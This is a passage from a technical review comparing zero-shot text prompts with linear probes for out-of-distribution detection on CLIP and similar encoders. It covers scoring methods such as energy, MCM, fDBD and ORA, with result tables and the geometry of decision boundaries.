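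| iNaturalist | 90.45 (60.35) | 93.02 (48.61) | 98.28 (6.46) |
| SUN | 91.50 (42.92) | 91.78 (40.90) | 93.47 (32.42) |
| Textures | 89.67 (46.95) | 91.96 (35.00) | 93.93 (26.45) |
| NINCO | 82.99 (74.24) | 84.88 (71.9) | 89.79 (55.39) |

| ViT-G | Zero-shot softmax | Pseudo-label probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 90.55 (56.49) | 96.01 (23.51) | 98.27 (6.29) |
| SUN | 92.75 (38.69) | 92.90 (34.41) | 93.27 (32.21) |
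| Textures | 89.70 (46.95) | 92.74 (30.38) | 94.31 (24.63) |
| NINCO | 83.38 (71.30) | 88.65 (59.32) | 90.4 (49.35) |

The two probes share their images, features and score, so the difference between them is the effect of human labels. The supervised probe is better in all sixteen rows, on both metrics. Averaged over the four test sets, human labels add 2.2 points of AUROC with ViT-B, 2.0 with ViT-L, 3.5 with ViT-H and 1.5 with ViT-G. (Labels only help this much in quantity: with ten labelled images per class, a ViT-G probe did worse than PLP on NINCO.)

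Going from prompts to PLP adds 0.9, 2.4, 1.8 and 3.5 points for the same four encoders. PLP therefore achieves between 28% and 70% of the supervised probe's total gain, with no steady trend by encoder size. The gains with the two smaller encoders may be overstated, because the zero-shot baseline on iNaturalist is four to five points below what Ming and colleagues reported.

This step is also less clean than the comparison between the probes because it changes both the classifier and the score. For ViT-G, Adaloglou and colleagues also scored the trained layers with MSP, so the two changes can be examined separately. The table gives AUROC. ImageNet-O is a set of 2,000 images that an older network confidently misclassified as ImageNet classes, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

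| ID and OOD datasets | Zero-shot softmax | PLP, MSP | PLP, energy | Supervised, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, NINCO | 83.4 | 86.7 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 88.1 | 86.6 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 92.7 | 95.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 |

With MSP, the pseudo-label layer is clearly better than the prompts only on NINCO, and it is worse on two of the four pairs. On average, it is 0.2 points better. Most of PLP's average gain appears only when energy replaces MSP.

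The layer is still useful, because energy works badly on the text similarities themselves. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) computed energy from CLIP's raw similarities at temperature 1, with ImageNet as the ID dataset. The AUROC was 42.7%, which is worse than guessing, while MCM reached 81.9% in the same test. At that temperature, energy ranks images almost entirely by the shared term. A trained layer has no such term, so PLP seems to help largely by producing logits that a better score can work on.

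### The exception on SUN

On SUN, the zero-shot score beats both probes with ViT-B and ViT-L. The margin is large by FPR95: with ViT-L, the prompts wrongly accept 29.83% of the images and the supervised probe 41.42%. (There is one more exception, on Textures with ViT-B, where the prompts beat PLP by 0.4 points of AUROC but not on FPR95.)

Adaloglou and colleagues attribute the probes' loss partly to a suspected class overlap between SUN and ImageNet. The overlap can't fully explain the loss, because the probes win with the larger encoders, where the overlap is the same.

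How the probe was trained may also matter. The energy-scored CLIP-L probe of Ming and colleagues had an FPR95 within two points of this probe's on iNaturalist and Textures, but eleven points lower on SUN, where it was about level with the prompts. Their CLIP-B probe beat the prompts on SUN. This isn't proof, because the two groups may have used different copies of the CLIP weights, but the SUN result now seems more specific to particular probes than a general advantage of text.

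### Better detection at the same accuracy

PLP barely changes classification accuracy. With ViT-G, the trained layer was 0.5 points more accurate on ImageNet than the zero-shot classifier that produced its labels, and with ViT-B and ViT-L it was less accurate. This is unsurprising because the layer is trained to copy the zero-shot classifier. It is unclear why the layer detects OOD images better than the classifier it copies, and Adaloglou and colleagues leave this to future work.

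Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest logit for each ID image, not on how high that logit is or on the logits for OOD images. Two classifiers can therefore predict the same class for every ID image and still differ greatly in how well they detect OOD images.

In a made-up example with two features, cat images have the embedding (1, 2) and dog images have (−1, −2), while the prompts for "cat" and "dog" differ only in the first feature. The text classifier's pseudo-labels are all correct. By the formula for the probe's rows, a layer trained on them has rows that are weighted sums of image embeddings. Its row for "cat" therefore points along (1, 2) and uses both features.

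| Image | "Cat" score along (1, 0), from text | "Cat" score along (1, 2), from training |
|---|---|---|
| A cat at (1, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| An OOD image at (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The text classifier and the trained layer both keep 100% accuracy, but the text classifier doesn't separate the OOD image from a cat, while the trained layer gives it a much lower score. The pseudo-labels depend only on the first feature, but the layer also learns to use the second because the two vary together across ID images.

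If something similar happens in CLIP, then the image features contain class information that the prompts don't use, and training on ID images recovers some of it. Nobody has tested this interpretation directly, but some of the ViT-G results fit it. Adaloglou and colleagues scored each test image by its cosine similarity to the closest ID training image, with no labels, class names or trained layer. This reached an AUROC of 84.0% on NINCO and 88.0% on ImageNet-O, about the same as the prompts' 83.4% and 88.1%. The relative Mahalanobis distance on the raw features, which uses human labels but no trained layer, reached 89.3% and 92.4%, about a point or less below the supervised probe. So a lot of what a detector needs is already in the image features, and the decision boundary itself may not be the important part. Replacing the linear layer with a small neural network made a negligible difference.

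Having ID images doesn't guarantee an improvement, however. De la Jara and colleagues fitted the plain Mahalanobis distance using pseudo-labels from a small CLIP model. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, its FPR95 was 37.7%, compared with 82.4% for MCM. With ImageNet, its FPR95 was 96.6%, compared with 60.0% for MCM.

Text can still express the missing information. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 mislabeled images from ImageNet's validation set that show no ImageNet object. CLIP ViT-L wrongly accepted 84.0% of them as ID when the prompts covered only the ID classes. Adding the correct names of the OOD objects as competing prompts reduced this to 21.5%. Nobody has those names in a real application, but the result shows that suitable text directions exist beyond those that the ID class names provide.

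Neither kind of classifier can make up for faults in the embedding. Adaloglou and colleagues altered 1,000 OOD images almost invisibly so that ViT-G's embedding of each one moved towards that of a random ID image. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the zero-shot AUROC dropped from 94.2% to 49.5%, about chance. They didn't test the attack on a probe, but it would presumably work there too, because a probe uses the same embedding.

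### Probing against full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the image encoder along with the classifier. Adaloglou and colleagues compared their supervised probes with published CLIP models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The probes' AUROC, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures and NINCO, was higher by 5.1 points with ViT-B, 5.7 with ViT-L and 7.3 with ViT-H.

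But they scored the fine-tuned models with MSP and the probes with energy. That difference alone could account for the gap, since Ming and colleagues' probe on CLIP-L gained 7.8 points of average AUROC when they switched it from MSP to energy. Without energy scores for the fine-tuned CLIP models, we can't tell how much of the 7.3 points comes from leaving the encoder frozen.

Probing compares less well with fine-tuning on NINCO, the cleanest of the five test sets, than it does on average. The fine-tuned ViT-B had a better AUROC than the probe (80.94% against 79.23%) and a much better FPR95 (63.70% against 78.31%). With ViT-L, the probe had the better AUROC, but the fine-tuned model's FPR95 was ten points lower. With ViT-H, the two methods had nearly the same FPR95.

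A second comparison avoids the mismatch by using energy to score both the probes and the fine-tuned models, although its three encoders aren't CLIP models. They learned from the labels of ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. On NINCO, the probes reached AUROCs of 95.2% to 95.9%, and the fine-tuned models reached 88.8% to 92.9%. This is better evidence for probing. The probes may do better because fine-tuning on 1,000 classes erases some of what the encoder had learned about the other 20,000, and that knowledge helps it recognise OOD objects. If so, the advantage may not fully carry over to CLIP.

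How one fine-tunes also matters. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, found that some CLIP models detected OOD images worse after fine-tuning on ImageNet than before, despite classifying better. Models that went through ImageNet-12K first, a larger set of classes, did better at detection without being more accurate. A follow-up by the same team, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), tried several fine-tuning methods. Training a linear probe first and then the whole network gave better detection than the zero-shot trend would predict at the same accuracy. So probing and fine-tuning need not be alternatives. (Tu and colleagues also used MSP for fine-tuned models and MCM for zero-shot ones.)

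### Accuracy as a predictor across encoders

PLP improves detection without improving accuracy, but the two are strongly correlated across CLIP encoders. Adaloglou and colleagues tested 25 image encoders, both CLIP models and others. They measured accuracy with a 20-nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicts the class from the 20 most similar training images, and OOD detection by similarity to the closest training image. Among the CLIP models, a linear fit on accuracy explained at least 92% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2\ge0.92$) on each of four pairs of datasets. On the CIFAR pairs, $R^2$ was 0.95 for CLIP and 0.82 for encoders trained on ImageNet.

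Both measurements depend on how well the features group similar images, which probably strengthens the correlation. Neither uses text prompts or a trained probe. Tu and colleagues did use prompts, scoring 51 zero-shot CLIP models with MCM, and found a strong correlation on five OOD test sets. The follow-up extended this to 84 models and to NINCO. However, the trend depended on the training data. On three of the test sets, models trained on OpenAI's data detected OOD images better than LAION models of equal accuracy. Fine-tuned models showed no clear correlation.

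Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between CLIP encoders with similar training data, but a poor guide for choosing between prompting and probing the same encoder.

### Newer encoders

No study seems to have directly replicated the three-way comparison on a newer image-text encoder. The available studies cover parts of it, mostly the zero-shot side.

SigLIP is similar to CLIP, but its training loss treats each image-caption pair separately. In tests by Tu and colleagues, the large SigLIP model was better than CLIP at both classification (75% against 72%) and zero-shot detection (an AUROC of 91% against 88%). Another model, ViTamin, was the most accurate at 79% but reached an AUROC of only 89%, so accuracy is a less reliable guide to detection when the training method also changes. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports higher zero-shot accuracy than the original SigLIP, but its classification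 results include no OOD test.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested SigLIP 2 on their 655 mislabelled images, alongside linear probes on DINOv2 and DINOv3, two encoders trained on images without text. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is measured against corrected ImageNet labels.

| Encoder | Classifier | ID accuracy | Best FPR95 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B | Text prompts | 73.5 | 87.0 | 69.1 |
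| CLIP ViT-L | Text prompts | 81.3 | 84.0 | 72.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H | Text prompts | 88.5 | 72.5 | 81.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Text prompts | 88.6 | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| DINOv2 | Supervised probe | 89.1 | 68.7 | 77.5 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised probe | 90.1 | 64.4 | 81.0 |

SigLIP 2 with prompts matches the DINOv3 probe on AUROC but is 7 points worse on FPR95. With so few images, each FPR95 has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The comparison also favours the probes because DINOv3 has more than three times as many parameters, and because each probe figure is the best of 21 scores, while each prompt figure is the best of seven. Comparing the prompts with a probe on SigLIP 2's own features would be far more informative. Among the eight zero-shot encoders in the study, AUROC was strongly correlated with accuracy, which extends the earlier correlation to newer models.

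Anyone repeating the comparison would have to choose the zero-shot score separately for each encoder. De la Jara and colleagues tested five simple scores on CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, and the best score changed with the encoder for 7 of 13 ID datasets. They also added checks to MCM, including one that rejects images whose best match is weak in absolute terms, which MCM does not measure. Of the OOD images that MCM wrongly accepted and the checks caught, this check accounted for 81% with CLIP and 78% with SigLIP 2. A probe that beats MCM on SigLIP 2 might therefore still lose to a better zero-shot score.

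## One geometric score on both kinds of boundary

In their main comparisons, Ming and colleagues and Adaloglou and colleagues used different scores for the probe and the text prompts. Demirel, Fumero and Locatello used the same score for both in *Look Around and Find Out* (2024), based on where an image lies relative to each classifier's decision boundaries. They published a revised version at NeurIPS as *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2025). The two classifiers performed almost equally well on average, but the probe was much better on some datasets and the text prompts were much better on others.

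### Projecting an image onto a boundary

Suppose a classifier assigns the image embedding $z$ to class $i$, and let $j$ be any other class. Moving $z$ along $w_i-w_j$, which is perpendicular to their boundary, until the two logits are equal gives the nearest point on the boundary:

$$z_{db}=z-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_j}{\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2}\,(w_i-w_j),\qquad d_{ij}=\lVert z-z_{db}\rVert=\frac{\ell_i-\ell_j}{\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert}.$$

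For a probe, the logits include the learned biases. The text classifier has no biases and its rows are $t_k/\tau$, so the temperature cancels. With $u=(t_i-t_j)/\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert$, the formulas become

$$z_{db}=z-(u\cdot z)\,u,\qquad d_{ij}=u\cdot z.$$

Multiplying all of a probe's weights and biases by ten would make its softmax far more confident, but it wouldn't move the boundaries or change the distances to them. A distance-based score therefore doesn't depend on how sharp the softmax is.

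### From distances to fDBD and ORA

*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) introduced the distance formula for ordinary image classifiers. It estimates the size of the smallest change to an embedding that would make the classifier choose class $j$. The distance $d_{ij}$ can be too short, because a third class may have the highest logit at the point where the logits of $i$ and $j$ are equal. Liu and Qin proved that $d_{ij}$ is never too long and that it is exact for the class with the nearest boundary. In their tests, the error was below 1.5%.

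ID images tend to lie farther from the boundaries than OOD images, presumably because the classifier is more decisive about them. But Liu and Qin found that this distance also grows as an image moves away from $\mu$, the mean embedding of the training images, and that this happens for ID and OOD images alike. An unusual OOD image can therefore lie as far from the boundaries as a typical ID image. Their detector, fDBD, corrects for this by dividing by the distance from the mean, and then averages over the other classes:

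$$S_{\text{fDBD}}(z)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{d_{ij}}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert}.$$

Demirel and colleagues use an angle instead. The points $\mu$, $z$ and $z_{db}$ form a triangle, and their score, ORA (OOD detection with relative angles), is the angle at $\mu$ for the class that makes it largest:

$$S_{\text{ORA}}(z)=\max_{j\ne i}\theta_{ij},\qquad \cos\theta_{ij}=\frac{(z-\mu)\cdot(z_{db}-\mu)}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert\,\lVert z_{db}-\mu\rVert}.$$

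In a two-class example, the text embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the image is at (0.8, 0.6) and the ID mean is (0.5, 0.5). The boundary is the line where both coordinates are equal, and the image's projection onto it is (0.7, 0.7). Relative to the mean, the image is at (0.3, 0.1) and its projection is at (0.2, 0.2). The cosine of the angle between these two vectors is 0.08/(0.316 × 0.283) = 0.894, so the angle is about 26.6 degrees.

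The table adds two variations. The first replaces the text boundary with the boundary of a made-up probe whose rows are (2, 0) and (0, 1) and whose biases are −0.5 and 0. The second keeps the text boundary but moves the ID mean.

| Boundary | ID mean | Projection | Distance | fDBD | ORA angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.141 | 0.447 | 26.6° |
| Probe | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.224 | 0.707 | 45.0° |
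| Text | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.141 | 0.333 | 18.4° |

Moving the mean lowers both scores even though the image and the boundary stay fixed. Both detectors therefore depend on ID images as well as the classifier.

### Where ORA's advantage comes from

By the law of sines, the fDBD ratio for a single boundary equals $\sin\theta/\sin\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the triangle's angle at $z_{db}$. When the mean lies on the boundary, as in the first two rows of the table, $\alpha$ is 90 degrees and the ratio is $\sin\theta$. Demirel and colleagues found that $\sin\alpha$ has nearly the same distribution for ID and OOD images. They argue that $\sin\alpha$ adds noise to fDBD, and that ORA does better because it omits this factor.

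In their ablation, however, nearly all of ORA's improvement over fDBD came from using the largest angle across classes, and removing $\sin\alpha$ made almost no difference. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, ORA had an FPR95 of 25.04% and fDBD 32.78%. When they averaged the angles over classes instead of taking the largest, ORA's FPR95 rose to 32.76%. On CIFAR-10, the averaged angles likewise gave 11.84%, compared with 11.85% for fDBD.

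The largest angle usually comes from a distant boundary, with a class that the image barely resembles. Using the smallest angle instead, which depends on a class that the image resembles almost as much as the predicted one, raised the FPR95 on ImageNet to 79.15%. This agrees with the earlier finding that the difference between the two highest text similarities is a poor score on ImageNet.

fDBD on text boundaries is also closely related to MCM. If all the text embeddings were the same distance $D$ apart, the average distance to the boundaries would be

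$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{s_{\max}-s_j}{D}=\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{s_{\max}-\bar s}{D},$$

which is the maximum similarity minus the mean, up to a constant. MCM at temperature 1 ranks images in nearly this way. What fDBD adds is the division by the distance from the ID mean, along with more weight on classes whose prompts have similar embeddings.

### Results with CLIP ViT-H/14

Demirel and colleagues used a ViT-H/14 model trained on LAION-2B, with ImageNet as the ID dataset. The table shows the FPR95 for each test set, the average FPR95, and, in the last column, the average AUROC, all in percent.

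| Classifier and score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, ORA | 14.12 | 22.97 | 28.01 | 38.28 | 25.85 | 94.13 |
| Probe, ORA | 6.66 | 30.35 | 33.79 | 24.95 | 23.94 | 95.03 |
| Text, fDBD | 9.31 | 22.32 | 29.15 | 40.12 | 25.23 | 94.08 |
| Probe, fDBD | 5.62 | 32.18 | 35.74 | 27.13 | 25.17 | 94.66 |
| Text, MCM | 17.81 | 26.04 | 35.07 | 41.12 | 30.01 | 93.23 |
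| Probe, energy | 7.26 | 34.62 | 41.32 | 37.02 | 30.06 | 92.77 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 3.64 | 30.71 | 34.72 | 21.21 | 22.57 | 94.49 |

The probe's average FPR95 is 1.9 points lower than the text classifier's with ORA and only 0.06 points lower with fDBD. MCM on text and energy on the probe differ by 0.05 points. The choice of classifier hardly seems to matter if we look only at the averages.

The choice of boundary matters a lot on individual datasets. With ORA, the text boundaries have the lower FPR95 on the two scene collections, SUN (by 7.4 points) and Places (by 5.8), while the probe has the lower FPR95 on iNaturalist (by 7.5) and Textures (by 13.3). With fDBD, the better classifier on each dataset is the same as with ORA. These differences are too large to be sampling noise, since a typical set has about 10,000 images and random sampling of the OOD images changes a single FPR95 by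 only around half a point.

The near-tie depends on the choice of test sets. Without Places, which has the worst known contamination, the probe's average FPR95 with ORA would be 20.7% and the text classifier's 25.1%. Without Textures, the text classifier would have the lower average, 21.7% against 23.6%.

By AUROC, the text boundaries have a much smaller advantage on scenes, 0.5 points on SUN and 0.2 on Places with ORA, while the probe's advantage on Textures is 3.6 points. So across all thresholds, the two classifiers separate scenes from ImageNet about equally well, and the text boundaries are better mainly at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. This suggests that the probe gives a small share of ImageNet images especially low scores, which lower its threshold.

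The comparison may not isolate the effect of the boundaries, because the two classifiers may also use different features. Demirel and colleagues say only that the probe uses features from CLIP's vision encoder. These could come from before the projection into the shared image-text space, where the text boundaries have to be.

It also covers only far-OOD images. The paper's appendix tests ORA on two near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-Hard, but with nine networks other than CLIP. On NINCO, ORA's FPR95 ranged from 45.5% to 71.8% across those networks, and no score was consistently best. It is therefore unknown whether probe and text boundaries would still perform equally well on near-OOD images. In Adaloglou and colleagues' ViT-H results on NINCO, the probe did much better than the text classifier, but the two classifiers used different OOD scoring methods.

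### ID images behind the "zero-shot" results

Demirel and colleagues label their results either "linear probing" or "zero-shot", and they put relative Mahalanobis distance under "zero-shot". The label evidently means only that they trained no probe, because they also apply it to KNN, which scores an image by its distance to the $k$-th nearest ID training image and so needs a collection of ID images.

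ORA and fDBD need the mean of the ID embeddings even when the boundaries come from text. The paper doesn't say which images this mean came from in the zero-shot results, or how many. Because the mean requires no labels, the text version of ORA still needs far less information than a probe. But it doesn't meet the strict definition of zero-shot detection, which allows no ID images. MCM is the only text-based method in the table that clearly meets this definition, and its average FPR95 is 4 to 5 points higher than those of fDBD and ORA.

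A rough estimate of the mean is probably enough. The average of $n$ randomly chosen ID images typically misses the true mean by $1/\sqrt n$ of the typical distance between an image and the mean, which is 10% for 100 images. In an ablation with ResNet-50, Demirel and colleagues replaced the overall mean with the mean of a single ImageNet class. For the five classes they tried, the FPR95 ranged from 24.75% to 31.48%, compared with 25.04% for the overall mean. But measuring the angle from the mean of each image's predicted class raised it to 43.02%. They report no such test for CLIP.

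The average of the class prompts would be a centre that needs no images, but the modality gap puts it far from the image embeddings. The paper reports no result for this centre.

Relative Mahalanobis distance needs much more, because its class means and covariance normally come from labelled ID images. (Pseudo-labels from the text classifier could stand in for human labels, but the paper doesn't specify which it used.) These statistics also define a linear classifier. The difference between the distances to two classes is

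$$\text{MD}_i(z)-\text{MD}_j(z)=-2(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+\mu_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_i-\mu_j^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_j,$$

where the terms quadratic in $z$ have cancelled. Setting this to zero gives a flat boundary, so choosing the class with the smallest distance is the same as using a linear layer with rows $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$ and biases $-\frac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$. This is linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear classifier without gradient descent.

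The best average FPR95 in the comparison, 22.57%, therefore comes from a method very close to a probe. If the class labels were ImageNet's own, this method used as much supervision as the trained probe. It doesn't have the best AUROC, as the probe reaches 95.03% with ORA and relative Mahalanobis distance reaches 94.49%.

### Why scenes might differ from plants and textures

Demirel and colleagues don't investigate why the better classifier changes between datasets, but their results rule out some explanations.

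The text classifier is also better on SUN and Places, and the probe on iNaturalist and Textures, when they are scored with MCM and energy. Those scores use neither distances nor an ID mean, so the geometric scores didn't create the split. ORA does widen the probe's lead on Textures, where switching from energy to ORA lowers the probe's FPR95 by 12 points, while switching from MCM to ORA lowers the text classifier's by only 3.

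Gradient descent doesn't seem to cause the split either. Relative Mahalanobis distance uses no trained layer, yet its FPR95 is within 4 points of the probe's FPR95 with ORA on all four datasets. The split seems to depend on whether the class information comes from images or text. This assumes the class means were averages of image embeddings.

Class overlap could partly explain why the text classifier has a lower FPR95 than the probe on Places. Demirel and colleagues say they removed OOD images whose classes are also ID classes, but filtering by class misses images such as a kitchen scene that contains an ImageNet object. If ImageNet objects are as common in the remaining images as in the Places images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked, the text classifier must have rejected at least half of the images that show them. The probe accepted more of the Places images, perhaps partly because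 it recognised more of the objects. In that case, the text classifier's lower FPR95 would be partly an artefact.

Overlap can't explain the whole pattern. The probe's lead is largest on Textures, even though Textures has about ten times as much contamination as iNaturalist, which should make the probe do relatively worse. Rerunning both classifiers on Places and SUN without the contaminated images would show how much of the text classifier's lead comes from contamination.

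Another possibility is that a probe learns the backgrounds of ImageNet's objects. Photographs of canoes usually include water, so the probe's row for canoes may also respond to an empty lake. Averaging the embeddings of canoe photographs would have the same effect, which is consistent with the similar results for relative Mahalanobis distance. The Waterbirds experiment of Ming and colleagues showed this kind of failure on a dataset designed to provoke it. The idea could be tested here by checking which classes the probe assigns to the SUN images it wrongly accepts. It doesn't explain why the text boundaries do so badly on Textures. The word for an object may fit a close-up of a pattern that looks nothing like ImageNet's photographs of that object, but this is also untested.

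The particular text classifier also matters. Adaloglou and colleagues tested a ViT-H model trained on the same data, probably the same model that Demirel and colleagues used, and found that the probe did better than the prompts on SUN. The energy-scored probes in the two studies have similar FPR95s on SUN, 32.4% and 34.6%. The text classifiers differ much more, with 42.9% for Adaloglou and colleagues against 26.0% for Demirel and colleagues on SUN, and 60.4% against 17.8% on iNaturalist. So the opposite results on SUN come mostly from the text classifiers, whose prompts and temperature may have differed, and any advantage of text on scenes depends on choosing these well.

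### The modality gap and distances

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, offer a theoretical reason to prefer boundaries learned from images. They consider one vector of length 1 per class and show that the vectors with the lowest cross-entropy are weighted sums of image embeddings, much like the rows of a regularised probe. These vectors therefore lie in $\mathcal S$, the space spanned by the training images. A text embedding $t_k$ may have a part outside $\mathcal S$, and if $W^*$ contains the optimal vectors and $R$ the text embeddings, then

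$$\lVert R-W^*\rVert_F^2\ \ge\ \sum_k 2\big(1-\lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathcal S}(t_k)\rVert\big).$$

The sum is zero only if every text embedding lies in $\mathcal S$. Hu and colleagues conclude that better prompts alone can't close the gap.

We can infer little about classification from the bound, because the part of $t_k$ outside $\mathcal S$ is perpendicular to every training image and contributes nothing to their logits. The bound may also be zero in practice. ImageNet has over a million training images, far more than a CLIP embedding has dimensions, so $\mathcal S$ may well be the whole space.

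A weaker version of the argument does matter for distances, though. Suppose the earlier example had a third coordinate in which images never vary, and the difference between the text vectors were (1, −1, 2) instead of (1, −1, 0). The image at (0.8, 0.6, 0) would still have a logit difference of 0.2, but its distance to the boundary would fall from 0.141 to 0.082. Its projection would be (0.767, 0.633, −0.067), where no image lies. Shrinking the distances for every pair of classes by the same factor would preserve the ranking by distance, but shrinkage that varies between pairs can change which boundary is farthest away. That might be why moving from fDBD to ORA slightly improved the probe's average FPR95 but not the text classifier's, though nobody has tested this.

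Hu and colleagues get boundaries from unlabelled images. They start with text embeddings and adjust them as test images arrive, using CLIP's predictions as soft labels. They report an FPR95 of 12.79% and an AUROC of 97.75% on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/16. The method also adds classes unrelated to the ID labels, so we can't tell from these results how much the image-based boundaries contribute by themselves.

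If text and images provide different information about the classes, using both could be better than choosing one. *Mitigating the Modality Gap* (2025) does this with SUPREME, which adds representative ID image embeddings to the text embeddings. ORA offers a simpler option, since its angles don't depend on feature scale and can be added across models. When Demirel and colleagues summed the angles from three ImageNet networks, the FPR95 was 22.53%, compared with 25.04% for the best single network. They don't report summing the angles from a probe and from text prompts on the same CLIP encoder, which would be an easy way to test whether the two classifiers compensate for each other's weaknesses.

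## How temperature, prompts and negative labels change the zero-shot result

Whether a probe beats text prompts depends partly on which zero-shot result it is compared with. With CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet as the ID dataset and iNaturalist as the OOD dataset, Ming and colleagues got an AUROC of 94.61% from text prompts, Adaloglou and colleagues got 89.55%, and Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) got 88.54% in *COOkeD*, a study of detectors that combine several classifiers.

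| AUROC on iNaturalist | Text prompts | Probe, MSP | Probe, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | 94.61 | 88.63 | 95.99 |
| Adaloglou and colleagues | 89.55 | not reported | 95.72 |
| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 88.54 | 89.07 | not reported |

The probe's AUROC hardly changes between studies. With MSP, it is 6 points below that of zero-shot prompting in one study and half a point above it in another, and nearly all of that change comes from the zero-shot score. With energy, the probe does better in both studies, but the margin depends on the zero-shot baseline. The probe's FPR95 is 9 points lower than the zero-shot FPR95 in Ming and colleagues' results and 28 points lower in Adaloglou and colleagues' results.

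(The close agreement between the two MSP probes is probably part luck. One classifies 79.39% of ImageNet images correctly and the other only 74.61%.)

### Weights, temperature or class names

Adaloglou and colleagues attribute the gap between their baseline and the original to different weights. They say Ming and colleagues used a version of CLIP from Hugging Face that was trained on different web data. But Ming and colleagues list the checkpoints in their appendix, and these are OpenAI's own, hosted on Hugging Face. They add that the copies in OpenAI's codebase give similar results.

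Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also used OpenAI's weights, and their zero-shot classifier had an accuracy of 67.01%, the same as that of Ming and colleagues. The exact match is partly due to chance, because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested on 45,000 of the 50,000 validation images. But the two groups' AUROCs differ by 6 points, so something other than the weights can cause a gap of this size.

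Temperature is a good candidate because it changes how MSP ranks images without affecting accuracy. Ming and colleagues used a temperature of 1, while Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got 88.54% with CLIP's own temperature of 0.01. Ming and colleagues reported that temperature makes little difference between 0.5 and 100, a range which doesn't include 0.01.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also ran MCM at temperature 1, and their results support an iNaturalist AUROC of 94.61% rather than 88.54%. Their average AUROC over three far-OOD sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a collection of varied photographs) was 91.33%. If Textures was at the 86.11% that Ming and colleagues measured and iNaturalist had stayed at 88.54%, OpenImage-O would have needed 99.3% to produce that average. With iNaturalist at 94.61%, OpenImage-O would have needed only 93.3%, which is much more plausible. This evidence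 is indirect, since the two groups may not have used exactly the same Textures images.

Temperature might explain why the baseline of Adaloglou and colleagues differs from that of Ming and colleagues, but this is only a hypothesis. Adaloglou and colleagues describe the score as the maximum softmax probability of the image-text similarities, without giving a temperature. Their result on iNaturalist is close to the one at a temperature of 0.01. However, almost all of the gap is on iNaturalist, and a different temperature would probably have affected all three datasets. With ViT-B, their baseline was 5.1 points lower than that of Ming and colleagues on iNaturalist, 0.6 points lower on SUN and 0.7 points higher on Textures. The pattern is the same with ViT-L.

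Different class names could produce such an uneven gap. The iNaturalist images all show plants, and ImageNet has few plant classes, so renaming those few might change the iNaturalist result a lot and the other results very little. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used the class names in OpenAI's code, which are edited for use in prompts, such as "vaulted or arched ceiling" instead of "vault". They write that earlier work, including the paper by Ming and colleagues, used the same list, and that the choice between raw and edited names has a "non-negligible impact".

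Nobody seems to have published the test that would settle this. It requires no training, only computing the similarities for each list of names and scoring them at both temperatures. Until someone does, it seems wise to treat any probe's margin over "zero-shot CLIP" as uncertain by several points unless the temperature and class names are known.

### Averaging prompts

Prompt ensembling puts each class name into several templates and uses the average of their embeddings as the class's row in the classifier, so scoring a test image takes no more computation than with one template. Ming and colleagues used five templates: "a photo of a", "a blurry photo of a", "a photo of many", "a photo of the large" and "a photo of the small". With CLIP-L, this lowered the average FPR95 on the four usual test sets from 38.17% to 35.23%. Their energy-scored probe on the same encoder reached 29.42%, so ensembling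 closed about a third of the gap.

Ming and colleagues found that their five templates were slightly better for detection than the 80 that Radford and colleagues had written for ImageNet. Ensembling also raised accuracy, by about 2 points with CLIP-B and 3 with CLIP-L, but the text classifier remained well behind the probe.

TAG (Liu and Zach, 2024) computes an OOD score for each of several augmented or shuffled versions of the prompts, then averages the scores instead of the embeddings. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with MSP as the score. Its average AUROC was lower than MCM's with ViT-B/16 (78.8% versus 80.1%) but higher with ViT-L/14 (83.2% versus 82.4%).

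### Sensitivity to wording

In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of changing the image and changing the text. Their detector has a prompt for each ID class plus OOD prompts such as "an unrelated object". It divides the exponentiated similarity of the best class prompt by the sum of the exponentiated similarities of all prompts, so an image scores low if an OOD prompt fits it well.

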